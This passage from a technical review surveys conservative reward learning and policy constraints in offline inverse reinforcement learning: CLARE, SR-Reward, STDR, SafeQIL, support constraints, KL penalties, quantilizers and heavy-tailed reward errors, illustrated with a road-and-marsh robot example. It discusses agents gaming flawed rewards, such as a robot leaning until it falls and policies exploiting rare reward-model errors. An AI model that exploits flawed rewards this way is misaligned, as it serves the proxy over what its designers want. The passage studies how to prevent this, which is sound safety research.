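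$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\rho_\pi}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(T,\hat T)\big] + 2D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\hat\rho_\pi, \rho_E) + 2D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\rho_E, \rho_E^{\text{true}}).$$

The expectation measures how wrong the model is in the places the policy visits. The distance between $\hat\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ measures how much the policy's visits in the model differ from the recorded expert's. The remaining distance is the sampling error in the demonstrations, which does not depend on the policy. Here $\rho_E^{\text{true}}$ is the expert's actual occupancy measure.

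The policy can therefore gain by avoiding places where the model is inaccurate, even if the expert went there. Let $c(s,a)$ be the model error at a state-action pair, multiplied by $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Moving a small share of visits from one pair to the pair with the lowest $c$ reduces the model-error term by that share times the difference in $c$, but increases the mismatch with the expert by up to twice that share. The move is worthwhile only if the difference in $c$ exceeds 2, which is the cutoff in Yue and colleagues' solution.

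The bound is weak as a numerical guarantee. The experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$, which makes the multiplier 198. A model error of 1% therefore adds 1.98 to the bound, while the largest possible difference between two policies is 2.

### Choosing which data to trust

The true model error is unknown, so CLARE estimates it from its dynamics model, a group of five neural networks that each predict a range of possible next states. The estimate for a pair is the width of the widest range, rescaled to between 0 and 1. CLARE treats a pair as reliable if its estimate is at most a threshold $u$, so a lower $u$ is more cautious.

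For example, suppose the data has 5,000 expert pairs and 5,000 from a mediocre driver, and 4,000 of each fall below the threshold $u$ and so are trusted. CLARE's formula gives every trusted pair a weight of 0.25, every untrusted mediocre pair a weight of zero, and every untrusted expert pair a weight of −2. The −2 exactly cancels the increase the pair would otherwise get for being expert data. Trusted expert pairs then receive 90% of the upward pressure on the reward, and trusted mediocre pairs receive 10%. If $u$ is high enough that all the expert pairs are trusted, the formula sets every weight to zero and CLARE loses this form of caution.

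Away from the data, CLARE directly lowers the reward only where the policy goes in the model. An accurate model of the fenced road keeps the policy out of the marsh, so CLARE, like ordinary IRL, never directly lowers the reward there.

### Tests on simulated robots

Yue and colleagues tested CLARE on four robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each dataset had 10,000 tuples, each recording a state, an action and the next state. The datasets were either all expert data, half expert and half mediocre, or half expert and half random. CLARE scored best in 11 of the 12 combinations of robot and data mix. The table gives true returns for the expert-only data.

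| Robot | Expert data | CLARE | Cloning | IQ-Learn | Naive pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 5,010.4 | 4,990.5 | 1,665.7 | 2,445.4 | 23.2 |
| Hopper | 3,603.2 | 2,604.5 | 1,436.1 | 2,854.4 | 34.5 |
| Ant | 5,172.8 | 3,940.3 | 1,797.9 | 375.4 | 48.1 |
| Half-Cheetah | 10,748.7 | 4,975.1 | 242.4 | 3,750.5 | −0.4 |

IQ-Learn represents the reward and the policy together through one value function. The naive pairing runs ordinary maximum entropy IRL but uses a conservative offline learner to find the policy at each step. Behavioral cloning beat this pairing in 10 of the 12 settings, so the conservative learner did not make up for a reward that was not lowered away from the data. However, the pairing's scores are so close to zero that its training may have failed for other reasons too.

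All of these tests used the same dynamics that produced the data, so they are evidence that a conservative reward helps when data are scarce, but not that it helps in a changed environment. The same limitation applies to a further experiment in which a new agent learned well from CLARE's finished reward by interacting with the simulator.

CLARE also directly keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, so its scores don't isolate the effect of the reward. In an experiment without the weights, though, its performance was worse and less stable.

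The best threshold $u$ was 0.6 in nine settings and 0.4 in three. Yue and colleagues chose $u$ for each setting by its true score, which an engineer without the true reward could not do. This choice doesn't explain CLARE's lead, since CLARE would still have come first in 11 settings with $u$ fixed at 0.6. But a poor threshold can greatly reduce the score. On Walker2d with half-random data, CLARE scored 2,990 at 0.6 but only 1,083 at 0.8. Too much caution also reduced the score on Hopper with expert data, from 2,606 at 0.6 to 1,954 at 0.4.

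The extra data helped only when it contained some good behavior. On Half-Cheetah, the agent scored 1,714 with 5,000 expert tuples alone. Adding 5,000 mediocre tuples raised the score to 4,889, while adding 5,000 random ones lowered it to 1,114.

### Teaching the reward to fade with distance

A simpler approach trains the reward to fall as the agent moves away from the demonstrations. Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025), in *SR-Reward*, start from the successor representation, which is the discounted number of future visits to each state-action pair, given the current one. Their version counts features instead of individual pairs. For features $\phi(s,a)$, a network learns a vector $M$ satisfying

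$$M(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[M(s',a')],$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the expert's next state and action. The reward is the length of this vector, and it is meant to be high for pairs that the expert visits often. The method doesn't ask what reward would make the expert's behavior optimal, so it comes closer to measuring familiarity than to inferring a preference.

By itself, the network often gives high rewards to unfamiliar pairs as well. Azad and colleagues therefore add random noise to recorded states and actions and train the network to give each altered pair $(\tilde s, \tilde a)$ only a fraction of the original reward:

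$$\text{fraction} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|\phi(s,a) - \phi(\tilde s,\tilde a)\|}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

With $\sigma = 0.3$, the value used in the robot-arm tasks, an altered pair keeps 37% of the reward at a distance of 0.09 and 5% at 0.27.

Offline reinforcement-learning algorithms trained on this reward did about as well as cloning on simulated walking robots. On harder tasks with a robot arm, one of the algorithms did better than cloning, scoring 71.0 against 51.4 for stacking cubes and 51.6 against 20.3 for turning a faucet. Training with noisy pairs matched or improved the results in the three robot-arm tasks where it was tested.

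The noise only reaches points near the demonstrations, and Azad and colleagues warn that the reward may still be far too high elsewhere. To test this, they had a new agent explore the Half-Cheetah simulator while learning from the finished reward. The agent did notably worse than one trained on the true reward, even though the dynamics had not changed. In the road example, noisy copies of the road cells might lower the reward at the edge of the marsh but not in the middle.

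### Penalizing rare states

Another option is to estimate how common each state is in the data and remove the reward from rare ones. *Learning Value Functions from Undirected State-Only Experience* (Chang, Gupta and Gupta, 2022) tried this on a robot arm that had to open a microwave. The paper's method learns a value function from recorded states and observed rewards, then rewards a new agent for moving to states with higher values. The method is not IRL, but it shares the weakness that the agent can seek out unfamiliar states with falsely high values.

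They fitted a simple density model, a mixture of two bell curves, to the recorded positions of the robot's hand. They set the value to zero at any position the model gave a probability below 1%. Every method they tested did poorly without any such limit, but agents solved the task consistently with the density model.

Setting the value to zero worked as a penalty because the task's reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so zero was the lowest value. In the marsh, however, a value of zero causes the problem. The density model also used only the hand's position, so it couldn't detect an unfamiliar object in a familiar place.

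Chang and colleagues also tried a design that needs no density model. It computes the value as $1 - \|\phi(s)\|$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of numbers that a neural network outputs for the state $s$. A state gets a high value only if these numbers are all close to zero, which they expected to be unlikely for unfamiliar states. This design also solved the task consistently.

### Verifying the stages of a task

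A failed state can still resemble the training data. For example, a gripper that has just missed a cube looks almost the same as one that has grasped it. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit check for such cases to a reward learned from videos.

Their method, STDR, uses a vision-language model to split expert videos into stages, such as approaching, grasping and placing. It then trains one network to recognize the current stage and another to estimate progress within it. With $K$ stages numbered from 0, an agent in stage $k$ that has made progress $p$ (between 0 and 1) receives

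$$\frac{k + p}{K},$$

or 1 if it has completed the task. Halfway through the third of four stages, the reward is 0.625.

STDR has three safeguards that can lower the learned reward. If a network trained to reconstruct familiar images reconstructs the current image poorly, STDR resets the stage to 0, which limits the reward to 0.25 in this example. If the image's features are too far from the expert's, STDR sets the progress to 0. For tasks that involve grasping, another network has to detect a stable grasp before the stage can advance.

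Yang and colleagues tested STDR on 14 simulated manipulation tasks with 30 demonstrations each. It beat two other learned visual rewards on every task. On three tasks, they also compared its success rates with those of a cloned diffusion policy, the type of policy that He and colleagues studied.

| Task | STDR | Cloned policy | Handwritten reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull cube | 0.959 | 0.120 | 0.955 |
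| Push cube | 0.943 | 0.129 | 0.931 |
| Pick up cube | 0.632 | 0.060 | 0.961 |

The comparison with cloning is uneven, because the STDR agent could practice in the simulator and received a reward of 1 whenever it succeeded. However, agents trained only on this success reward almost never succeeded at these tasks.

Without the grasp check, the reward moved on to the next stage too early, and agents often carried an empty gripper to the target. Yang and colleagues did not report a similar test for the two safeguards against unfamiliar images, so it is unclear how much they helped. On videos of a real robot, STDR gave low rewards when the robot failed, for example by dropping an object, while the other two learned rewards stayed high.

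### Limiting values instead of rewards

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) applies caution to action values. The agent observes the task reward but has to infer the safety rules from safe demonstrations. An unsafe shortcut with a high task reward could therefore get a high value.

Their algorithm, SafeQIL, trains a discriminator to estimate the probability $d(s)$ that a state belongs with the demonstrations. It mixes the task reward with a safety penalty of $\log d(s)$, giving the penalty more weight as $d(s)$ falls. SafeQIL also finds the demonstrated state most similar to the current one and discourages the action value from exceeding the value there. (The paper's formula minimizes cosine similarity, which as printed would select the least similar state.)

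In the road example, the effect of the value limit depends on which state counts as most similar. The marsh route has an inferred value of 10. If a marsh cell most resembles the last road cell, the limit is that cell's value of 9, and the marsh still looks better than the road. If it most resembles the first road cell, the limit is 5 and the two routes tie. With a task reward of 0 in the marsh, the safety penalty alone keeps the robot on the road only if $d(s)$ is below about 7% in each marsh cell.

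Papadopoulos and Vouros collected 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. They measured the task reward and a cost for breaking safety rules, and compared SafeQIL with the same learning algorithm without safety measures.

| Task | SafeQIL cost | Unconstrained cost | SafeQIL reward | Unconstrained reward | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 34.2 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 27.5 | 11.4 |
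| Point Circle | 29.3 | 392.2 | 27.1 | 58.8 | 24.3 |
| Car Button | 70.1 | 299.3 | −3.8 | 19.5 | 14.1 |
| Car Push | 57.2 | 245.4 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL's caution lowered its cost in every task compared with an unconstrained agent, but it also lowered its reward considerably, to below zero in two tasks. The human demonstrators it learned from were safer still, with a cost of zero throughout, and they earned more reward than SafeQIL in three of the four tasks.

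The value limit seems to make results more consistent but not safer on average. In Point Goal, removing it lowered the average cost from 34.2 to 29.0, but the standard deviation across three training runs rose from 2.7 to 14.0. With so few runs, the difference between the averages is weak evidence of a real effect.

### Recognizing what is unfamiliar

All of these methods need a way to measure unfamiliarity or generate unfamiliar examples. A measure learned from the same data as the reward can fail in the same places. SafeQIL's discriminator, for example, learns from demonstrated states and states the agent has visited. If a marsh appears in neither, the discriminator's output for it is arbitrary. The discriminator can learn to recognize the marsh only after the agent has entered it.

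Measures based on a network's internal features have a similar problem. Chang and colleagues' formula $1 - \|\phi(s)\|$ gives unfamiliar states a low value only if their features are far from zero. If the network drifted toward a typical output on those states, as Kang, Setlur and colleagues often observed, they would get an ordinary value.

CLARE partly avoids this difficulty because it estimates uncertainty only for recorded pairs. But it measures uncertainty about the dynamics, which can be predictable even where the reward is unknown or terrible. Suppose the mediocre driver's 4,000 trusted pairs were all recorded while crossing a marsh. The model predicts the crossings well, so CLARE gives them positive weights, and 10% of the upward pressure on the reward goes to driving through marsh.

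A planner also makes the measure's occasional failures more serious. Suppose a detector rules out each of the 50 unfamiliar paths with 95% probability, independently of how good the path looks. There is still about a 23% chance that at least one path both escapes detection and looks better than the road, in which case the planner leaves the road.

Sometimes everything in a new environment is unfamiliar. After a snowfall, the road may look as unfamiliar as the marsh in the robot's camera images, so every cell gets a penalty of 3. The return for the five-cell road then falls from 5 to −10, while the return for the two-cell marsh falls from 10 to 4. This increases the marsh's advantage from 5 to 14.

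## Keeping the policy close to demonstrated behavior

After the snowfall, every cell got the same penalty, and the planner could still choose the marsh. Another approach limits the policy and leaves the inferred reward unchanged. The limit is usually on how far the policy can move from one copied from the demonstrations, because the copied policy's mistakes don't lead it toward inflated rewards.

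A distribution constraint keeps the policy's action frequencies close to the expert's, while a support constraint permits any action that appears in the data, however rare. Suppose a paved track of three cells is a shorter route to the goal than the road, but few of the recorded drivers knew about it. Suppose also that someone has removed the fence around the marsh.

| | Road | Track | Marsh |
|---|---|---|---|
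| Share of recorded trips | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Copied policy's probability | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Inferred return | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| True return | 5 | 7 | −30 |

The copied policy assigns a small probability to entering the marsh even though no demonstrator went there, because a neural network that outputs probabilities rarely outputs exactly zero.

Matching the recorded frequencies exactly gives an average return of 5.2. Under a support constraint, the planner can choose between the road and the track, so it always takes the track and gets 7. Without a constraint, it takes the marsh and gets −30. The support constraint works better than exact matching here because the best recorded action is rare. But it relies fully on the inferred reward for rare actions. If the track were dangerous and the inferred reward did not reflect this, the planner would take it on every trip instead of one in ten.

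### Reweighting the copied policy

The most common distribution constraint is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy $\pi$ and the copied policy $\pi_0$. For a single choice with inferred return $\hat r(a)$, the planner maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\hat r(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't help, so $\hat r(a) - \lambda \log(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a))$ must be the same for every action. Solving for $\pi$ gives

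$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\, e^{\hat r(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'} \pi_0(a')\, e^{\hat r(a')/\lambda}}.$$

The best policy is therefore the copied policy, reweighted by the exponential of the inferred return divided by $\lambda$. In a task with many steps, the same formula holds in each state if we replace $\hat r(a)$ with an action value that includes later penalties. If $\pi_0$ chooses actions uniformly at random, the result is the entropy-regularized policy from the first section.

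| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Road | Track | Marsh | True average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (pure copying) | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 5.16 |
| 4 | 84.4% | 15.3% | 0.3% | 5.19 |
| 2 | 76.2% | 22.8% | 1.0% | 5.09 |
| 1 | 50.6% | 41.1% | 8.3% | 2.90 |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 19.1% | 77.7% | −21.83 |
| Zero (pure optimization) | 0% | 0% | 100% | −30 |

No value of $\lambda$ does much better than copying. Weakening the penalty makes the track more likely, but it raises the marsh's probability by a larger factor because the marsh has the highest inferred return. If the copied policy gave the marsh a probability of exactly zero, no finite reward could raise it, and weakening the penalty would lead the planner to the track.

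### Leaving recorded actions unpenalized

Gao and colleagues designed a support constraint that treats all sufficiently common actions alike. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the support in state $s$ as the actions with $\pi_0(a \mid s) > \epsilon$. Their method, OSC, trains the policy to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\; a \sim \pi}\Big[-Q(s,a) \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{1}\big(\pi_0(a \mid s) > \epsilon\big)\Big],$$

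where $D$ is the dataset, $Q$ is the learned action value and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 inside the support and 0 outside. An earlier method, SPOT, replaces the indicator with $\log \pi_0(a \mid s)$, so it penalizes an action more the rarer it is.

In the example, SPOT picks the track only if $\lambda$ is between about 0.65 and 0.91. A weaker penalty leads it into the marsh, and a stronger one keeps it on the road. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, OSC picks the track for any $\lambda$ above 3, because a larger bonus for staying in the support doesn't affect the choice between the road and the track. Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern on a simulated walking robot, where small values of $\lambda$ worked poorly and large ones all worked about equally well.

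Setting the threshold $\epsilon$ too low includes actions with unreliable values in the support, and setting it too high excludes good actions. A small error in an action's estimated probability can also add or remove the whole bonus if the action is near the threshold. Gao and colleagues therefore estimate these probabilities with a diffusion model. When they used a less accurate model instead, OSC did poorly on many datasets.

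The D4RL benchmark scales scores so that 100 is roughly expert performance. On nine of its datasets from simulated walking and hopping robots, OSC's scores totaled 818.2, compared with 773.0 for SPOT and 466.7 for behavioral cloning. The gains were largest where the most common recorded action was not the best one. On one hopping dataset of mediocre quality, OSC scored 100.9, SPOT 86.0 and behavioral cloning 52.9. On six maze datasets, OSC's scores totaled 374.3, slightly behind the best method's 378.6.

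Tests on these datasets show that a support constraint limits errors in learned action values. They don't measure how well the constraint handles a wrong inferred reward, because the datasets include the true reward for each step.

### Sampling from the best fraction

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which limits how much more likely any action can become than it was under a base distribution. MIRI, the research institute where she worked, summarizes the method in *New paper* (2015) as choosing at random from the top few percent of the base distribution, ranked by expected utility. Here the base distribution is the copied policy and the ranking uses the inferred return.

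A quantilizer with fraction $q$ gives each action in the top fraction a probability of $\pi_0(a)/q$. An action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left, and the rest get none. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as under copying, so for any harm $c(a) \ge 0$ that the inferred reward omits,

$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\, c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a \pi_0(a)\, c(a).$$

In the example, the top 10% of the copied policy's choices consist of the marsh, with probability 0.1%, and the track, with probability 9.9%. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ therefore enters the marsh on 1% of trips and takes the track on the rest, for a true average return of 6.63. The marsh's true return is 40 below its inferred return, so the average hidden harm per trip rises from 0.04 under the copied policy to 0.4. With $q = 0.01$, the robot enters the marsh on 10% of trips and the true average return falls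 to 3.30. With $q = 0.001$, it always enters the marsh.

The KL penalty does worse because it limits an average over actions rather than the increase in each action's probability. At $\lambda = 1$, the KL divergence is only 0.66, yet the marsh is 83 times as likely as under copying. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ has a larger divergence, 2.3, but can't multiply any action's probability by more than ten. MIRI reports Taylor's proof that quantilization is the best strategy among those that limit expected harm in this way.

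The guarantee is useful only if the inferred reward's errors are mainly overestimates. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that if hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, either copying or maximizing the reward gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If neither is limited, only pure copying keeps a guarantee. Suppose the road has a hidden benefit of 1 and the track a hidden harm of 9. The two nearly cancel under the copied policy, so its average hidden harm is close to zero. But a quantilizer that almost always takes the track loses the road's offsetting benefit, so its average hidden harm is close to 9.

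Carey tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed rewards. One game rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a reinforcement-learning agent trained on that reward leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers cloned only the human demonstrations that scored best on the flawed reward. They beat the reward-maximizing agents in all three games, but clearly beat ordinary cloning only in the hopping game, with $q = 0.01$. They did somewhat worse than cloning in the other two, including a pinball game, which was the only one of the three where the theory gave a guarantee.

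### When the factor multiplies

Applying a quantilizer separately at every step can greatly weaken the guarantee. Suppose an accident requires five unusual choices in a row, each with a probability of 1% under the copied policy. The chance of an accident is then one in ten billion. If a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ makes each choice ten times as likely, the chance rises by a factor of 100,000, to one in 100,000. Over $T$ steps, this factor can reach $(1/q)^T$, which is over a million for $q = 0.5$ and 20 steps. Limiting the factor to ten over 20 steps requires $q$ to be about 0.89 at each step, which leaves little room to improve on the copied policy.

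The factor stays at $1/q$ if the quantilizer chooses a whole plan at once. A simple version draws ten complete plans from the copied policy and carries out the one with the highest inferred return. No plan can become more than ten times as likely as it was under the copied policy, because each draw adds at most the plan's original probability.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to choosing a policy for a Markov decision process and models the hidden harm as an unknown penalty in the reward. If the penalty adds up over the steps, it is enough to ensure that the new policy visits no state-action pair more than $1/q$ times as often as the copied policy does. The post gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so quantilizing a policy is not fundamentally harder than optimizing one.

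*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weaker optimization limits an agent's planning everywhere, even where the reward is correct, and that the added safety is probably not worth the lost capability. A small $q$ limits planning less but also gives less protection against errors in the reward.

### Rare but enormous errors

If the reward errors are heavy-tailed, keeping the KL divergence from the copied policy small may give no protection against them. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies then have arbitrarily high inferred return and arbitrarily small KL divergence, but no higher true return than the copied policy.

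Suppose that, under the copied policy, the error in a plan's inferred return exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. One new policy raises the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred. This increases the average inferred return by about 20, with a KL divergence of 0.08. A second policy raises the chance of an error above one million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. This also increases the average by about 20, but with a KL divergence of about 0.00015. Although the larger errors are rarer under the copied policy, the second policy stays closer to it because it needs to produce them less often to get the same increase.

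If the errors have light tails, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in inferred return. If the errors are also independent of the true return, and the true return has light tails but no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty eventually produces policies with arbitrarily high true return.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models for language, and the results were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that one of the models overrated. If a policy produced the best example they found 1% of the time, it would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.026 in reward. These results are reassuring about those two models, but a reward inferred from a robot's demonstrations could have quite different errors.

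They also point out that their bad policies are not the only ones that score well, so training need not find them. They are more worried about a fixed cap on the KL divergence. Under such a cap, once the inferred return is high, a policy can raise it further by making rare errors more extreme while giving up true quality.

A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ can raise the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a million to at most one in 100,000. This limits the harm but doesn't guarantee a benefit, because a very high inferred return may still come almost entirely from an error.

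### A support constraint as the lowest possible reward

A support constraint turns out to be an extreme form of the conservative reward from the previous section. Many offline algorithms apply the constraint when they update action values:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a':\,(s',a') \in D} Q(s',a').$$

The maximum covers only actions recorded in the next state $s'$. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) prove in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that if this update settles on a solution, that solution is the same as the one from planning for the worst case over a set of environments that all match the data on recorded state-action pairs. In these environments, an unrecorded action sends the agent to a state it can never leave, where each reward can be anything between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$.

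The worst of these environments gives $-r_{\max}$ at every step after an unrecorded action, for a total of $-r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. With $r_{\max} = 20$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this is −200. No recorded action can have a lower value, so a planner that assumes the worst case gains nothing by choosing an unrecorded one. Forbidding unrecorded actions therefore leads to the same plan as assigning them the lowest possible reward forever.

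The equivalence also means that if a state has no recorded actions, every action there has the same value of −200, so the planner has no basis for choosing among them.

Milder penalties correspond to a less extreme worst case. Ni and colleagues consider an imaginary opponent that can change the dynamics to hurt the agent but is itself penalized by $\alpha$ times the KL divergence from the true dynamics. To a first approximation, the opponent lowers an action's value by $\gamma/(2\alpha)$ times the variance of the next state's value. The planner therefore stays close to ordinary optimization when $\alpha$ is large and becomes very cautious when it is small.

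### Planning for the average without a penalty

Ni and colleagues use this analysis to question whether caution is always the right default. They instead propose a Bayesian agent that maximizes its average return over many plausible models of the environment. The agent also uses its history since it started acting, so it can infer which model is most accurate.

In an example of the Bayesian agent's advantage, an agent chooses 100 times between two slot machines. The first has a 50% chance of paying 1 on each play, and the data contain no plays of the second. A sufficiently cautious agent always plays the first. The Bayesian agent tries the second for a while and then settles on whichever seems better. If it chooses correctly after ten tries, it earns on average 3 less than the cautious agent's 50 when the second machine pays 20% of the time, and 30 more when it pays 80% of the time.

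The NEUBAY algorithm represents the plausible models with 100 neural networks and trains the agent on long imagined sequences of steps, often between 64 and 512. With short sequences, training depends heavily on the estimated value of the final state, and that estimate can be far too high without a penalty for uncertainty. NEUBAY doesn't use such a penalty, but it does limit its reliance on the models by ending a sequence when the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset.

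On 33 datasets, NEUBAY set a new best average score on seven, and three of these improvements were statistically significant. Its overall average was below the best conservative method's on all four groups of tasks. The gap was small for D4RL's walking and hopping robots, at 80.1 against 83.6, and large for mazes, at 28.8 against 64.9. The kind of data made a big difference:

| Data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
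|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

Adding a strong penalty to NEUBAY lowered its average score on the walking and hopping robots from 80.1 to 57.4, while small penalties changed it little. But on one narrow hopping dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues therefore don't claim that caution is always harmful, and they suggest restoring the penalty where safety matters most. NEUBAY did worst on data with narrow coverage, which is common in expert demonstrations.

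A bigger obstacle to using this approach with an inferred reward is that the robot never sees the true reward. The Bayesian agent learns about the second slot machine by seeing its payouts, but a robot that drives through the marsh doesn't find out that each cell subtracts 20 from the true reward. It can learn about the dynamics as it goes, but its uncertainty about the reward stays the same unless somebody gives it feedback. Without feedback, maximizing the average over that uncertainty is the same as planning with the mean reward, which can lead the robot into the marsh.

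An agent that observes rewards can still fail if some of the observations are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that maximizes its expected true reward, given everything it has observed. The paper constructs cases with $n$ risky states in which this agent loses $1 - 1/n$ per step in the long run, out of a maximum reward of 1. The agent settles on one state that looks good and cannot discover that the reward signal there is false.

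The average loss falls to zero if the agent can check each state's reward from elsewhere, either from a state known to be safe or from more than twice as many states as could be giving false signals. The paper counts a supervisor's actions as one source of this evidence, because they provide information about states the agent isn't in.

### What the limit refers to in a new environment

A limit on actions relies on those actions still having the same effects as before. After the electrician swaps the two-button robot's wires, a strong KL penalty or a support constraint keeps the robot pressing green in the hall, just as copying the demonstrations does.

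Limiting the states the robot visits can work better. An expert that started in the hall spent 90% of its discounted time in the charging room, and a robot that has to match that share will press red after the swap. A support constraint that only limits the robot to rooms the expert visited isn't enough. The expert visited both rooms, so the robot may stay in the hall, where it still receives the shaped reward for pressing green.

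Kwa and colleagues cite work by Laidlaw and others, which shows that a KL penalty on actions can be ineffective and proposes constraining which states the policy visits instead. But Kwa and colleagues' proof about heavy tails also covers KL penalties on the states visited.

A limit on states also depends on how the engineer describes them. The road robot could stay at positions that appear in the demonstrations, or it could stay on the kinds of surface that appear there:

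| Change | Recorded positions only | Recorded surfaces only |
|---|---|---|
| Fence removed | Takes the road | Takes the road |
| Road blocked, paved detour open | Waits at the barrier | Takes the detour |
| Road flooded, paved detour open | Drives into the water | Takes the detour |
| Snow on every cell | Takes the road | Has no permitted route |

Restricting the robot to surfaces seen in the demonstrations helps when the road is blocked or flooded, because it can still take a detour with a familiar surface. Restricting it to demonstrated positions helps in snow, because the road is still in the same place. The demonstrations contain neither floods nor snow, so the engineer has to decide which changes in appearance should matter. When no permitted route exists, the robot can stop and alert an operator, if stopping is safe.

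Quantilization has a related problem, because its guarantee limits the agent's harm only relative to that of the copied policy in the new environment, where copying may itself be dangerous. On the flooded road, the copied policy drives into water whose true reward is 100 below the inferred reward, so a guarantee of at most ten times that harm gives no protection.

Gao, Carey, Ni and their respective colleagues all ran their experiments under the same dynamics that produced the data. Most direct evidence about changed dynamics comes from pure copying, the strictest limit on actions. Copying beat reward inference from a single environment in Villin and colleagues' random environments, but it failed on Fu and colleagues' damaged robot. The closest test of limits on features is Amin and colleagues' work on matching new objects to familiar ones, which changed the objects rather than the dynamics.
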